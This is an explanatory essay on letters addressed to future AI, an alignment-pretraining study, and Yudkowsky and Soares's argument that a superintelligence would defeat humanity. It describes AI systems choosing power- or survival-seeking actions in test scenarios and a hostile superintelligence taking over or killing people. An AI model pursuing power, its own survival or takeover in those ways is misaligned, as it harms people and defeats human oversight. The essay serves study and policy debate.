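A few people have tried to bargain with future AI systems by writing to them. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2017) is written for AI systems to read and lists reasons why exterminating humanity would not be in their interest. Miller, Häggström and colleagues (2023) followed with a longer letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*. Yampolskiy, who argues that humans could not fully control a superintelligence, helped to write it.

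The letter assumes that its reader neither loves nor hates people. It points out that living humans might be useful later, and that bringing humanity back from extinction would take a lot of resources. Other AI systems might not trust a machine that had seized human property. An apparent chance to kill everyone might be a trap, or a test in a simulation. The machine might have misunderstood its own goals. If its only goal is a large number of paperclips, the letter suggests, it could set its internal counter to infinity, treat the goal as met and shut down.

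Chakrabarti's epistle revises this letter and asks for less. It accepts that AI systems may one day supersede people, and requests only a delay, perhaps of several hundred years, and consultation with a reasonably large number of reflective humans. It also appeals to the machine's self-interest. A superintelligence that spreads across space cannot fully control the distant agents it creates, because signals travel no faster than light. If it spares its own creators, it may help establish a norm that protects it from those agents. The argument is ingenious, but it works only if the agents care about the norm, and a machine able to choose their goals would probably find a more direct way to protect itself.

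Such letters could work in two ways. The first is that a finished superintelligence reads one and finds it convincing, which seems unlikely. A reply under *Should we publish arguments for the preservation of humanity* points out that an advanced AI would be much better than people at inventing such arguments. It would also know the objections to them. One of Miller's readers, answering on behalf of a machine that wants only to make squiggles, said it would keep humans until it was sure they weren't useful.

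Training is the more promising route. Developers train language models on text from the internet, so a letter posted there might slightly influence a later system. Chakrabarti hopes for this but says the attempt is probably "quixotic".

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether text about AI affects the character of models trained on it. They trained several versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version's training text included millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well when much was at stake. Another version's included a similar amount of stories about AI systems behaving badly. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which would tempt a machine that wanted power or survival.

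The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about good AI systems. On a separate set of questions that the documents did not cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. Most of the difference remained after the kind of further training companies use to make chatbots helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model.

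This is evidence that the mechanism exists, at least for answers to multiple-choice questions. But the researchers used about 5.5 billion tokens of good examples. To match that, people would have to write a million letters of about 4,000 words each, and the largest models are trained on far more text than these were. Developers can easily add such documents to their training data, but a member of the public can add very little.

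The letters also differ in content from the documents in the experiment, which described AI systems that did the right thing and explained why. The letters address a machine that is thinking about killing everyone, so a model might learn from them that AI systems think about this. The danger of a letter backfiring looks small, though. The model trained on bad examples chose the bad action 51% of the time at first, up from 45%, but it was no worse than the ordinary model on the separate questions and became better than it after further training. Stories about an AI system that keeps its promises would still probably be more useful than pleas for mercy.

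Anyone can also write a letter arguing the opposite. A reply with the same title, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, but the subtitle "reasons not to preserve", argues against the letter point by point, although its writer does not endorse the conclusion. Other readers thought that parts of the letter sounded like threats. One proposed pleading instead with the people trying to build a superintelligence, who are certainly easier to reach.

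### If AI systems would not respect humans at all

If neither training nor bargaining would protect people, they should not build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares make this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training and do not understand them well enough to choose their goals.
2. A superintelligence produced in this way would therefore want strange things, which it could get more of without humans.
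3. It would win a conflict with humanity.
4. Developers could not correct their mistakes afterwards, because the first serious mistake with such a machine would also be the last.
5. So if anyone builds one with anything like present methods, everyone will die, and nobody should.

Agar would dispute step 4, since he expects developers to correct many small failures along the way, but Yudkowsky and Soares think experience with weak systems may not carry over to a system that could defeat everybody. Christiano would dispute step 2, because he thinks a superintelligence might care about humans a little. Neither objection means that building a superintelligence is safe, and Christiano still thinks a takeover could well kill billions of people.

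The conclusion is also narrower than "not at all" suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers could in principle shape an AI's values. But they argue that nobody is close to knowing how to make a kind superintelligence, and that developers won't learn soon enough if companies carry on as they are.

They want an international agreement. In his 2023 article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to limit the computing power anyone may use for training, and to lower the limit as methods improved. He also wrote that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. International control has gained wider support since then. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Hinton has joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain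 AI. However, Hinton does not want to give up AI, because he thinks it offers too many benefits.

People would lose those benefits if they refused to build AI systems that would have treated them well. Miller calls himself a "doomer", but he had a stroke at 57, and *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me* describes how his own health became entangled with the dilemma. About 60 million people die each year. If a friendly superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. That is about 0.4% of the people alive today, so a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by nearly four points. Someone should therefore accept a delay if they think the risk is large and expect the time to be used well, but not if they think the risk is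 tiny.

A ban that only careful countries obeyed could make matters worse by leaving AI development to careless ones. Yudkowsky is willing to use force to prevent this, but an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country might start a war that killed a great many people.

If development continues anyway, individuals can still vote, protest, refuse to work on the most dangerous systems and report what they see inside companies. Stored food and water might help after a smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack that cut off the electricity, but people can do little to protect themselves from a hostile superintelligence, even with a bunker.

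They should also be careful about giving up on ordinary life. A woman who sees a 30% chance that everyone will be dead in twenty years still has a 70% chance of needing her savings. In 1948 C. S. Lewis advised people who were afraid of the atomic bomb to spend their time on sensible human things, such as teaching, bathing the children or playing darts with friends. This is good advice for people who have already done what they can, but it is a poor excuse for not trying.

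### Preparations that help in more than one case

| If AI systems would respect humans | What people should do | Who recommends it | What they lose if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By default | Build fairly soon and prevent misuse | Few people outright; Rafizadeh finds the answer plausible | Possibly everything, with no second attempt |
| Only if developers shape their values in time | Learn to instil care, and perhaps a fallback, before building | Hinton, LeCun and most alignment researchers | Time, if shaping was unnecessary; possibly everything, if it only seemed to work |
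| Only as part of a bargain | Set up trade and keep promises while humans have leverage | Salib and Goldstein; Istvan and Degroot favour good treatment more generally | Control, if AI systems use the concessions against people |
| Not at all | Stop anybody from building a superintelligence | Yudkowsky and Soares | The benefits of a friendly AI for as long as the ban lasts |

The ability to stop AI development is the most widely useful preparation. It is the only real protection if AI systems would not respect humans at all. It gives developers more time if they have to shape the systems' values, and it lets humans keep their leverage for longer if they have to bargain. Even if AI systems would be kind by default, people lose little by being able to stop development, as long as they don't stop it for too long.

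Better ways to find out what AI systems want would help nearly as often. Developers could check whether training had worked, and humans could check whether an AI system meant to keep its side of a deal. Governments would also have better evidence about which of the four answers is right.

Other preparations are useful only under some answers. Giving AI systems a mother's care for humans, or a concern for human survival, helps only if developers can make it last. Property rights for AI systems make sense if humans can bargain with them, but those rights would help a hostile system buy what it needs for a takeover. Building advanced AI quickly is wise only if it would be kind to humans by default.

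Some preparations can also conflict. If governments shut down data centres to prevent a takeover, AI systems that might have bargained would have more reason to fear people. Governments could reduce this conflict by storing the systems they shut down and promising to consider running them again once it was safe. The promise would require very little of governments, and it might matter a great deal if AI systems turned out to care about it.
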